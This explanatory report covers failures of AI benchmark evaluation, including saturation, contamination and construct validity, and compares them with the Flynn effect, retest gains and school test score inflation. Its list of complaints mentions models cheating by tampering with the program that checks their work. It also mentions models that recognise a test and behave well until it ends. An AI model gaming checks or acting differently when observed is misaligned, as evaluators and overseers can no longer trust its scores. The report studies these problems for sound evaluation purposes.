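# What intelligence testing, software verification and drug trials teach about failures of AI evaluation

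## What an AI evaluation is and how it can fail

An AI evaluation is a procedure for finding out what an AI system can do, or how it tends to behave, by giving it tasks and scoring the results. Most of the systems evaluated are large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text and then adapt to answer questions, write code or operate software. Developers rely on evaluations to compare models and to decide whether a model is safe to release. Lawmakers rely on them too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that several provisions of the European Union's AI Act refer to benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models.

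Critics say, among other things, that models have seen the questions on these tests beforehand and that the scores do not measure what they are named for. Psychologists, factory researchers, software engineers and drug regulators all faced versions of these criticisms decades earlier. Better technique solved the problem in some cases, but in others the parties are still arguing because they never agreed on what they were trying to measure.

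### From a question to a claim

GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, is about as simple as a benchmark gets. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use it to identify the parts of every benchmark: a phenomenon of interest (here, multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (giving short answers to the word problems), a metric (the share of answers that exactly match the key), and the claim that someone makes about the model based on the score.

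Before running a test, evaluators have to specify exactly what they are testing. Besides the model's name, Carro and colleagues include its version, its settings, the tools it may use and the amount of text it may produce. For tasks that take many steps, such as repairing a large program, the model works inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it search files, run commands and recover from errors. In the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) therefore treat the model and its scaffold together as the thing being tested. A better scaffold can raise the score even if the model stays the same.

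The next step is to score the answers. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks in their review relied at least partly on exact matching, and 17.1% used a language model to judge some of the answers. A language model judge helps when a correct answer can be written in several ways, such as "0.5" and "1/2", but it can also make mistakes.

The result is always a table, with a row for each system, a column for each task and a mark in each cell. Aggregation turns a row into a single number, usually the average. A lot goes missing at this point. Two models that both score 60% may have failed on quite different questions. The average also hides luck. Suppose a model has an even chance on each of 100 questions. The standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the swing due to chance, is

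$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05,$$

or five percentage points, so a fresh set of equally hard questions could easily give 45% or 55%. With 2,500 questions the figure drops to one point. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

The remaining step is to infer something people care about from the score. "The model answered 90% of these problems" is an observation. "The model can reason mathematically" is a broader claim, and "the model can safely check an engineer's calculations" goes further still. Each inference needs premises from outside the test: that the questions are a fair sample, that the model had no shortcut, and that the work resembles the questions. These premises fail in mundane ways. Bean and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that reuse AIME, an American mathematics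 competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score is a poor guide to how a model will handle larger numbers.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Some evaluations measure capability, which is what a system can do, and others measure propensity, which is what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the most productive arrangement and still give older workers worse jobs. A harder scheduling problem would not reveal this fault, because it is not a lack of skill.

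The two also call for different mathematics. Item response theory, the standard statistical theory of tests, gives the chance of success on a question as

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the question and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong from weak. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half. More ability always helps.

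More of a tendency does not always help. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues offer a choice between a certain \$10, a 50% chance of \$30 and a 1% chance of \$500. On average these are worth \$10, \$15 and \$5, so the middle option is best. A reckless system goes for the \$500 and an over-cautious one takes the \$10, and both get it wrong even if their arithmetic is flawless. So the formula needs a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$:

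$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and $A$ scales the curve so that its peak is 1. Once $a$ is adjusted for narrow intervals, success is nearly certain in the middle of the interval, about 50% likely at either limit, and unlikely outside it. If $b_u$ goes to infinity, the tendency can never be too strong, and the formula reduces to the ordinary one for capabilities.

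The researchers tried this on six families of language models, which they pushed toward either extreme of four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, being introverted, and giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks outside it, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted better than either alone. These results are encouraging, but a model has little to gain from hiding a preference for red. Safety claims usually concern tendencies such as deception, and a model that recognises the test could pass by behaving well until it ends. A model cannot fake an ability this way, because without the ability it would have to get the answers from somewhere else.

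### Words from older kinds of testing

A construct is a property that a test is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly. Honesty is a construct because an examiner can see a model's statements but has to infer whether the model is honest.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of a score for a particular use, according to the definition that Shepard (2016) takes from the American professional standards for testing. The same mathematics test may therefore be a good basis for placing a pupil in a course but a bad one for rating the pupil's teacher. Construct validity is narrower. It is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Shepard describes "a century of disagreement" about validity, and the disagreement continues.

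Reliability is consistency, which *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) describes as the extent to which scores agree across occasions, editions of a test or raters. For the review by Bean and colleagues, two reviewers independently read a random sample of 46 of its papers, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This moderate agreement is a reason not to rely on the decimals in the review's percentages. A test can also be highly reliable without being valid. For example, measuring the head with a tape gives nearly the same reading every time but is useless as a test of intelligence.

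The remaining terms apply to experiments. Carro and colleagues distinguish capability tests from impact evaluations, which measure how an AI system's help affects people. For example, a laboratory might run an impact evaluation to find out whether a chatbot helps biology students plan experiments.

- Random assignment means that chance decides who gets the chatbot, for instance by a coin toss for each student, so that the keenest students do not all end up on one side.
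- The control group is the students who work without the chatbot. Their plans show how well the others would probably have done anyway.
- Blinding means keeping people ignorant of who is in which group. The markers can grade every plan without knowing whether its author had the chatbot.

Students will notice whether they have a chatbot, so the trial can be only partly blinded. A drug trial can use a dummy pill to keep patients from knowing which treatment they received. An ordinary benchmark has no control group, and the closest equivalent is a baseline, a score used for comparison. Bean and colleagues found a human baseline in 32.4% of benchmarks.

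### The main complaints

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that some researchers now speak of an "evaluation crisis". The complaints behind that phrase are a mixed bag:

- A benchmark suffers saturation when the leading models score so close to the top that it no longer tells them apart.
- Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, or in sources the model can reach during the test.
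- Cheating covers cases where a model earns the marks by a route the author of the task never intended, such as tampering with the program that checks its work.
- Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is taking a test, and a model that has it may behave differently elsewhere.
- Selective reporting means that developers publish their flattering results and keep the rest, a practice which, according to Kearns, has distorted Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models.
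- The link to real outcomes is often weak, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.
- Many constructs are unclear: among the benchmarks in the same review that defined what they measured, 47.8% relied on a contested definition.

Saturation is the easiest of these to quantify. By early 2025 the best models scored over 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge. In response, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented 2,500 much harder questions in over a hundred subjects. The organisers offered a \$500,000 prize pool to attract experts, and nearly 1,000 contributed. Questions went to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed to answer them correctly. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached the reviewers. The best score on the full finished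 exam was 8.0%, from OpenAI's o1.

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% on the exam by the end of 2025. In February 2026, *Watson & Holmes*, a paper on another reasoning benchmark, put the top score on the exam's public leaderboard at about 38%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model of that name, released in November 2026, scored 74.2% with tools.

The first and last scores in that climb are not quite comparable. The organisers had thrown out questions that models of the time could answer, so the low starting score was, as they write, partly "by design". The later score comes from a model with tools, at its highest effort setting. Neither fact seems likely to explain most of a 66-point rise in under two years. The exam can still distinguish between models (the same table lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%), but top scores have far less room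 to rise than they did.

Harder questions would give scores room to rise again, but they would not settle what a high score means. Phan and colleagues wrote that high accuracy on their benchmark would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own. Whether answering such questions amounts to expertise is a separate problem from running out of hard ones.

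### Engineering problems and conceptual problems

If a thermometer reads two degrees high, anyone can find the error by putting it in melting ice, where it shows 2 °C instead of 0 °C, and correct it by subtracting two from every reading. The maker, the owner and the owner's doctor may disagree about who should pay for a new one, but they agree on what a correct reading would be. This is an engineering problem because the parties agree on what success would be and lack only the means to achieve it.

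A problem is conceptual if the parties would still disagree even if their instruments were perfect, because they disagree about what they are measuring or what would count as success. For example, a test of "creativity" might ask people to list uses for a brick and give points for the number of unusual ones. A critic objects that creativity means making things other people value, which listing odd uses for a brick does not do. A defender replies that the word just means fluency with unusual ideas. Even if the test had no scoring errors and gave identical results on every repeat, the critic would have no reason to change their mind.

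Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a similar distinction for AI. They separate debates about whether a definition captures what people want it to capture from debates about whether the instruments measure what was defined. Their running example is measuring text that demeans social groups. Researchers pick the groups, fix a definition, and list signs of demeaning language, such as likening a group to animals. Then annotators count the signs. If the annotators miss half of them, better training may help. If somebody objects that the list leaves out common slurs, training won't help, because the annotators are already counting what they were told to count. The researchers have to revisit the definition. Once everybody accepts a new one, the remaining work is engineering again, so a problem can change from one kind to the other.

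A single failure often contains both kinds. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in Anthropic's line, refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam and still scored 53%. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the model, describes how its rank depended on how testers handled refusals. It came at or near the top when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the refused prompts in its place, but dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures. Part of this is an engineering problem, since a tester with access to a version that does not refuse could measure how much it knows. But someone choosing a product wants to know what the product will do, including when it refuses, while someone tracking the progress of AI wants to know what the underlying model can do. Better access would make both measurements more accurate, but they would still differ.

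### Why look at older fields

AI evaluation is young, and most of its disputes are unresolved. Older fields have disputes that are settled, or that have at least run for longer. Intelligence testers spent a century scoring something they could not observe, in people who had good reason to prepare for the tests. Factory researchers had to ask whether workers changed their behaviour because they were being studied. Software engineers who prove programs correct learned how much a proof depends on how "correct" is defined. Drug regulators deal with companies that run the trials of products they hope to sell. Wallach and colleagues make the general case for learning from older fields by drawing on social science, where researchers have measured abstract and contested concepts such as ideology and democracy for over fifty years.

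A precedent of this sort is evidence about AI, not proof. Some differences between language models and human test-takers can help the tester. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note, for example, that a model can be given thousands of questions, which few people would sit through. Other differences undermine methods borrowed from human testing. Psychologists look for the abilities behind test scores with factor analysis, a technique that finds a few hidden quantities to account for the pattern in many results. Kearns found that when researchers apply it to language models, the dominant quantity is largely a stand-in for the model's size, which its developers chose. People have no such setting, so the psychologists who developed the method never had to allow for one.

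## Rising IQ scores: the Flynn effect

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three IQ points a decade through most of the twentieth century in most of the countries where researchers have looked. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand who showed in the 1980s how widespread it was. The rise is well established, but psychologists still disagree about whether people became more intelligent. AI researchers disagree similarly about newer models that outscore older ones.

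### How norms hid the rise

An IQ is a position relative to other people, so it can stay the same while everybody improves. Before publishing a test, its makers give it to a large sample chosen to represent the population. They assign an IQ of 100 to the sample's average score and make its standard deviation, the typical spread around the average, worth 15 points. These reference figures are the test's norms. If the sample averaged $m$ correct answers with a standard deviation of $s$, someone with $x$ correct answers has

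$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15 \cdot \frac{x - m}{s}.$$

Suppose a sample tested in 1950 averaged 40 correct answers with a standard deviation of 10, and a sample tested in 1975 averages 45 on the same questions. A child who gets 45 right has an IQ of 107.5 by the old norms and 100 by the new ones. Publishers re-norm their tests every couple of decades by testing a new sample and setting its average to 100, which removes the improvement since the last sample from the scores.

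In *Searching for Justice* (1999), Flynn describes finding the rise in test publishers' manuals. To show that a new edition agreed with the old one, publishers gave both to the same people, who always scored higher on the older edition. Children who averaged 100 on the 1972 norms of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children averaged 108 on norms from 1947 and 1948. Because the children were the same, the difference had to come from the samples used to set the norms, which meant that Americans in 1972 were better at the test than Americans in 1947.

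A journal found this evidence fragmentary, so Flynn collected every study he could find in which one group had taken two or more of the main tests. The 73 studies, with 7,500 participants, implied that white Americans had gained 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Arthur Jensen, a psychologist who believed that IQ tests measure a general mental ability, cautioned that the samples might be biased, the questions had changed between editions, and children might simply be maturing earlier. Better schooling could also raise scores on questions about school subjects. Jensen proposed looking at young adults who had taken an unchanged test with little cultural content, and he expected to find no gains. One such test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people find the piece that completes a pattern.

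The data Flynn published in 1987, from 14 countries, showed the largest gains on this kind of test, where he too had expected little gain. Scores among Dutch, Belgian and Israeli conscripts had risen 18 to 20 points in a generation. In *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, Flynn describes the Dutch figures as "a bombshell in my letterbox".

Later work has mostly confirmed the size of the effect. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined 271 samples covering almost four million people in 31 countries, tested between 1909 and 2013. Overall scores rose by 0.28 points a year. Scores on fluid tests, which call for reasoning with little prior knowledge, rose by 0.41, while scores on crystallized tests, which draw on learned knowledge such as vocabulary, rose by 0.21. The gains were smaller in recent decades. Fuchs (2025), in *Measurement-invariant IQ trajectories*, gives a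 range of two to four points a decade from large meta-analyses, including one by Trahan and colleagues (2014).

### What re-norming fixed

Old norms do practical harm. Many services for people with intellectual disabilities have used an IQ of 70 as a cutoff, and about 1 person in 44 falls below it when the norms are current. If scores rise by 0.3 points a year and nobody updates the norms for 25 years, only about 1 in 161 falls below it, although nobody's standing among their contemporaries has changed. The real swings were larger. According to Flynn, the share of American children eligible for the label "mentally retarded" went from 1 in 23 in 1949 to 1 in 213 in 1989, partly because the criterion itself changed. Psychologists seem not to have noticed that each new edition of the test put thousands of children back under the cutoff.

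Outdated norms also distorted research. A famous adoption study had found that adopted children scored 20 points higher than their biological mothers, which seemed to show that good homes raise IQ substantially. When Flynn corrected for the old norms, the gap shrank to between 10 and 13 points.

Fresh norms, or a correction for the age of old ones, solve this problem. Jensen compared IQ testing to measuring people's height by their shadows. At any one moment the shadows rank people correctly, but comparing noon shadows with late-afternoon ones makes people seem to have grown. A school that wants to know which pupils are struggling needs only the ranking at one moment, so it can use IQ scores without anyone knowing why they have risen. The parties agreed that a correct score would show a child's standing among children of the same age today, so only the technical work of producing that score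 remained.

Re-norming could not explain what had risen. Flynn thought the gains were far too large to be gains in intelligence in the ordinary sense. By one comparison of British scores on Raven's test, at least 70% of people born in the late nineteenth century would have had an IQ below 75 on modern norms. Jensen had written that a baseball fan with an IQ that low might be vague about the rules. Flynn asked whether most Victorians had been unable to understand cricket. The British comparison is shaky because, as Flynn acknowledged, the people born earliest took the test in old age, when scores on Raven's decline. The Dutch figures don't have this weakness, and they imply that a teacher brighter than 75% of her senior students in 1952 would have been less bright than 75% of her senior students in 1982. Flynn doubted that Dutch teachers had experienced this.

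Pietschnig and Voracek do mention researchers who saw signs of rising intelligence in the falling age of top chess players and the growing number of patents. But those trends have many other possible causes, such as more players and more inventors.

### Measurement invariance

Part of this argument can be made precise. An IQ test consists of several subtests, such as defining words or arranging blocks to match a pattern. Write a person's score on one subtest as

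$$x = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon,$$

where $\eta$ is the person's ability, measured from the average of the earlier generation. The intercept $\tau$ is the expected score of someone with $\eta = 0$, the loading $\lambda$ is the number of points that each unit of ability adds, and $\varepsilon$ is random error that averages zero.

Measurement invariance is the condition that people with equal ability get equal expected scores whatever generation they belong to. The expected score is $\tau + \lambda\eta$, so the condition holds at every level of ability only if both generations have the same $\tau$ and the same $\lambda$. If the loading is the same but the intercept may have moved, the change in the average score is

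$$\Delta\bar{x} = \Delta\tau + \lambda\,\Delta\bar{\eta}.$$

An invented subtest that asks how two things are alike has $\tau = 20$ and $\lambda = 4$. In 1950, a person of average ability can expect 20 points. By 1980 such questions are common in schoolbooks, and everyone gets three more points than an equally able person would have got in 1950. The intercept and the average score have both risen from 20 to 23, but average ability has not changed. An examiner who still uses the 1950 formula will conclude that ability rose by $3/4 = 0.75$ units, or about 11 IQ points if a unit is one standard deviation.

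The examiner would need other subtests to find the mistake. If ability really rose by 0.75 units, a subtest with a loading of 2 should have gained 1.5 points and one with a loading of 1 should have gained 0.75. Suppose the first gained nothing and the second gained 0.1. No single rise in ability produces all three results, so at least one intercept must have moved. Researchers test for this with multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. They fit the equations for all the subtests to both generations at once, then force the loadings and intercepts to be equal across generations and check whether the fit gets much worse.

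The method cannot detect a change that raises scores in proportion to the subtests' loadings. If familiarity with tests had added 3, 1.5 and 0.75 points to the three subtests, for example, the scores would look exactly as they would after a real rise in ability. So a test that passes the check may still have changed in some way that the ability does not explain, although a test that fails it has changed in such a way.

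In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) ran the check on five sets of scores. Three were Dutch: an adult intelligence test from 1967 to 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 to 1995 and a children's test from 1982 to 1993. The other two came from other researchers' earlier publications. The team concluded that invariance across generations was "untenable". Some but not all subtests had a uniform bias, which gave one generation the same unearned advantage at every ability level. In the equation, this bias is a shift in $\tau$.

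The whole gain on these tests therefore can't be treated as a gain in the abilities they were built to measure. Those abilities may still have risen, because a shifted intercept may account for only part of a gain. The bias can also lower scores. Fuchs cites a reported decline in French IQ scores that turned out to be a rise once other researchers allowed for changes in how the questions worked.

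### What could have raised the scores

If better schooling were the cause, the largest gains should be on material that schools teach, but Flynn found close to the opposite. In English-speaking countries, gains on the arithmetic, general information and vocabulary subtests were small or nil, while scores on the subtest about what two things have in common rose by perhaps 20 points in a generation. Schools might instead have taught children to solve unfamiliar problems in general. Flynn replied that the tests are meant to measure this general ability, so anyone who proposes this has to explain why the improvement didn't show up elsewhere. For example, American high-school students' scores on the Scholastic Aptitude Test fell during the last two decades of the gains he had measured.

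The psychologist Richard Lynn attributed a gain of at least 15 points over 50 years to better nutrition and pointed to a similar rise in height. But better nutrition should also improve thinking outside the test room, which brings back the puzzle about cricket. Flynn also found no trace of the Dutch wartime famine in the trend, although a generation that went hungry should score worse if Lynn is right. Pietschnig and Voracek found some support for the nutrition explanation. Worldwide gains slowed from about 0.72 points a year between the world wars to 0.21 during the Second World War. They suggest that poor food and stress may have been responsible but did not test this directly.

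If rising scores reflect greater test sophistication, or skill at taking tests of a given kind, the gains mean little outside the test. Flynn called this explanation a nonstarter. Coaching and repeated testing can raise an individual's score, but the studies that Pietschnig and Voracek cite still found substantial gains after allowing for changes in how people take tests, such as a greater willingness to guess.

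Flynn later favoured a change in habits of thought as the explanation. As Fuchs describes it, modern schooling trains people to classify things abstractly and reason about hypothetical cases, an outlook Flynn called "scientific spectacles". Someone without them, asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, might answer that you use one to hunt the other, when the tester wants to hear that both are mammals. This explanation fits the pattern in the data, where gains are large on matrices and similarities and small on vocabulary and arithmetic. It is also consistent with Victorians having been able to understand cricket. However, Flynn knew the pattern before he settled on the explanation, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

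The newest large analysis, *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026), doesn't settle the argument. It followed 1,187 children in Louisville, Kentucky, who took three editions of the Wechsler test between 1957 and 1999. Scores rose by about three points per decade of birth. For eight of the eleven subtests, the gain was not proportional to the subtest's loading on $g$, the general factor that psychologists extract from the tendency of people who do well on one subtest to do well on others. The paper's statistical model fits the data poorly, scoring about 0.62 on an index where 0.95 is the usual target, so the estimates for single subtests deserve some caution.

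Some psychologists call such gains "hollow" because they do not track $g$. Giangrande and colleagues disagree, arguing that $g$ is a statistical summary that should not be equated with intelligence, and that nobody dismisses the damage from fetal alcohol syndrome because it does not track $g$. The disagreement depends partly on whether intelligence is a single real quantity, which psychologists have debated for even longer. More precise data on the eleven subtests would not resolve the disagreement, since both sides can accept the same data.

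### Falling scores in Germany

The rise in scores may have stopped, at least in some places. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population*, compared 19,474 German 15-year-olds from representative samples tested in 2012, 2018 and 2022. The pupils had 14 minutes to identify the two missing elements in each of 16 sequences of geometric figures. Performance fell by 0.34 standard deviations on the estimate of underlying ability and 0.38 on raw scores. The researchers convert these declines to 4.68 and 5.17 IQ points per decade, counting 2012 to 2022 as eleven years.

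Because the items passed the invariance check, the team treats the decline as a real loss of ability. They suggest that figural reasoning may matter less than it used to, perhaps because pupils with smartphones spend less time reading maps, drawing and solving puzzles. On this view people are specialising, and a drop in one skill needn't mean a drop in intelligence. They present this as speculation and also consider that the Flynn effect may be reversing generally.

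However, pupils took the test on paper in 2012 and on a computer in 2018 and 2022, and about three quarters of the decline in estimated ability came between 2012 and 2018. The team concludes from the invariance result that the new format was not a cause. But if working on a screen made each item harder in proportion to its loading, the invariance check would not detect the effect. Between 2018 and 2022, when the format stayed the same, estimated ability fell by only 0.09 standard deviations, about 1.4 IQ points.

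Fuchs found a rise over a similar period. In samples from German-speaking countries, scores on Raven's matrices rose by about four points a decade between 2001 and 2024, also on items that passed the invariance check. This study, with 1,223 participants across four samples, is much smaller than the German one. But the two tests are closely related, so the opposite results make it hard to conclude that reasoning in general is rising or falling.

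### Old and new language models

AI benchmarks usually report the share of correct answers, so re-norming does not hide progress as it did with IQ. But as with IQ, there is still the question of what has risen. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies this question with an experiment that nobody could do on people.

They took 56 base models, meaning language models that developers have not yet adapted into assistants. They divided the models into those from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe mixing material that resembled test questions into a model's initial training. The researchers then compared accuracy on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems, using the equation

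$$A = \alpha\max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, $c_e$ is the point below which models do no better than guessing, $\alpha$ is how quickly accuracy grows beyond that point, and $r$ is the score from guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. $\theta$ works like a shift in the intercept $\tau$, with computation in place of ability.

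Newer models led older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. The models trained on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before MMLU, and on about 600,000 math problems before GSM8K. The lead on both tests fell to half a point, too small to distinguish from chance, because the older models gained much more from the extra training than the newer ones did.

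The team also created the gap on purpose by giving only some of the older models the extra training. Those models then scored about 9 points higher than the rest on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. The gap closed again when the team trained both groups further.

Another check separated skill at the test format from memory of the questions. The usual scoring method for ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Scored this way, newer models were no better than older ones. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 11 or 12 points. When they removed the list of options from MMLU, the newer models' lead shrank from about 7 points to less than 1. If the newer models had simply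 memorised MMLU, changing the format of ARC and HellaSwag should not have given them an advantage on those tests.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues posted the first version of this work in July 2024, and the models they tested are now old. MMLU has since become saturated, so we can infer little about today's best systems from the leads they measured on it. But they found the same pattern on five other benchmarks and in 36 models trained to follow instructions. Outsiders often cannot repeat the experiment on a leading commercial model because they lack permission to train it further.

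Other researchers have tried to account for familiarity without retraining models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate each question on 18 scales, most of which measure the knowledge or reasoning it demands. One scale, "atypicality", measures how unusual the question is, because common questions may have appeared in a model's training data. The ratings are based on written descriptions of each level, so a model's ability score doesn't depend on which other models are in the comparison. An IQ, by contrast, always depends on the sample of people used to set the norms.

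Flynn could not give the children of 1947 a month of practice on matrices to see how much of the later rise in scores came from test sophistication. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could run a similar experiment on language models, because an old model can be trained again. Their results come close to settling the question for MMLU. The newer models were better at multiple choice but did not know noticeably more, so their advantage was mostly test sophistication.

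GSM8K is harder to interpret. Its extra training was hundreds of thousands of math problems, and a model that works through them may well learn some mathematics. Perhaps the newer models led because they had already learned it, and the older ones caught up by learning it too. Flynn made the same point about schools, arguing that an ability is still real if it was taught. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept that preparation can be legitimate, and compare it to runners training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Their adjusted scores are useful to a developer choosing a base model to train further. Someone who plans to use a model as it is would want the unadjusted score, because it reflects the preparation the model already has.

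## Coaching, practice and leaked questions in examinations and AI benchmarks

Extra training was enough to bring older language models level with newer ones on MMLU. Preparation raises people's scores too, and psychologists have measured by how much. They use the term "retest effects" for the gains people make when they take the same test again or a similar one (Pallentin, Rummel and Danner, 2026, *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*).

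*Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) reports that in some settings 25% to 50% of job applicants take ability tests more than once. Across the 75 samples it combined, retaking a test raised scores by an average of 0.24 standard deviations, or about 3.6 IQ points, slightly more than the Flynn effect adds in a decade. Gains were larger when people took the identical test again and when they had coaching in between.

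*Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting* (Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr, 2002), a study of 4,726 applicants for police jobs, found that scores on identical tests rose at the second sitting and again at the third. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018), a meta-analysis of 122 studies and 153,185 people, found no further gains after the third. Across four meta-analyses, including that one, the gain from the first sitting to the second ranges from 0.23 to 0.42 standard deviations.

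An afternoon with a test booklet presumably doesn't make anyone more intelligent, so most of the score gain comes from skill at taking tests or memory of the questions. This does little harm when everybody has practised equally, since the ranking stays the same. An employer could come close to equal practice by giving all applicants two practice tests. The problem is worse when someone has a strong incentive to prepare people for one particular test year after year.

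### Kentucky's school tests

In the 1990s Kentucky rewarded or penalised schools based largely on changes in pupils' scores on a state test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). Good results could earn teachers a statewide total of millions of dollars in bonuses, Education Week (1998) reported, and bad results could bring sanctions such as outside intervention. Policymakers knew that multiple-choice tests had encouraged drilling, so KIRIS also required pupils to write essays and show their mathematical reasoning step by step.

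Scores rose quickly. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined whether pupils had learned more. It compared KIRIS with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils, with no consequences for their schools. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose a lot on KIRIS and not at all on NAEP. In mathematics, Kentucky's gains on NAEP were about a quarter of those on KIRIS. Other states had gained about as much on NAEP without KIRIS, so even that quarter may have had nothing to do with the program. High-school pupils' KIRIS gains in reading and mathematics did not appear on the ACT, a college admissions test.

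NAEP served here as an audit test, a test of the same subject that nobody has a reason to prepare for. Pupils should do better on both tests if they have learned more mathematics, but only on the state test if they have just learned how to do that test.

Other states had results similar to Kentucky's. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) made the same comparison for Texas in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, and Ho and Polikoff (2025) collect several more in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*. The gains below are in standard deviations.

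| Pupils and period | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, grade 4 reading, 1994–1998 | 0.31 to 0.49, depending on ethnic group | 0.13 to 0.15 | Klein and colleagues |
| New York, grade 8 mathematics, 2005–2009 | over 0.5 | under 0.1 | Ho and Polikoff |
| 26 states, 2003–2005 | 0.12 | 0.03 | Ho and Polikoff |

The comparison is between changes in scores, so a constant difference between the tests does not distort it. Pupils may well try less hard on NAEP, for example, but this does not affect the trend if they try equally little every year. A growing difference would distort the comparison. If schools began keeping weak pupils away from only one of the tests, the trends would diverge even without coaching. A few years later, there was a dispute in Kentucky over whether the state's 1998 gain in NAEP reading came from excluding more pupils with disabilities.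 *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's own reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported.

Koretz blames score inflation on predictable tests. He told Education Week (2008) that a test samples a subject much as a poll samples voters, and that this is harmless until people have an incentive to concentrate on the sample. If the geometry questions are always about triangles, teachers can stop teaching circles. Ho and Polikoff call this reallocation. They reserve "coaching" for training in features of the test that aren't part of the subject, such as eliminating implausible answers to a multiple-choice question. Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that matching the test more closely to the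 curriculum does not prevent reallocation. Triangles and circles are both in the curriculum, so a test can ask only about curriculum topics and still let teachers skip circles.

Richard Phelps, a critic of this research, disputes the whole explanation in *Source of Lake Wobegon*. (The title refers to the discovery in the 1980s that nearly all American states were reporting above-average scores.) He considers the evidence against high stakes thin and blames lax security and cheating by educators. Koretz and Barron found that the Kentucky schools with the largest gains tended to do unusually well on reused questions compared with new ones, but teachers could produce that pattern either by drilling pupils on old papers or by leaking questions. A survey of Kentucky's teachers fits drilling better. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz,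 Barron and colleagues (1996) report that teachers credited their schools' initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills.

Whatever the cause, the scores overstated what pupils knew, at least if the state wanted them to know mathematics in general. Ho and Polikoff point out that diverging trends are not necessarily evidence of inflation unless someone has specified what the score is supposed to show. A state that cared only about the content of its own test could count the KIRIS gains as a success. That defence is hard for Kentucky to make, because it designed KIRIS partly to reflect the NAEP frameworks.

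### New papers on the same scale

Examiners can protect against leaks by using new questions. They keep a secure pool of questions, limit how often each one appears, and assemble parallel forms, which are different exam papers built to the same plan. But a new paper is never exactly as hard as the old one. After Kentucky replaced KIRIS with another test, Education Week (2001) likened comparing scores from different tests to comparing race times on different marathon courses.

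Equating corrects for this difference in difficulty. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes several designs. In the simplest, examiners give each of the two exam papers to a randomly chosen group, so any sizeable difference between the groups' average scores must come from the papers. When the groups took their papers in different years, examiners use an anchor, a set of questions that both groups answered.

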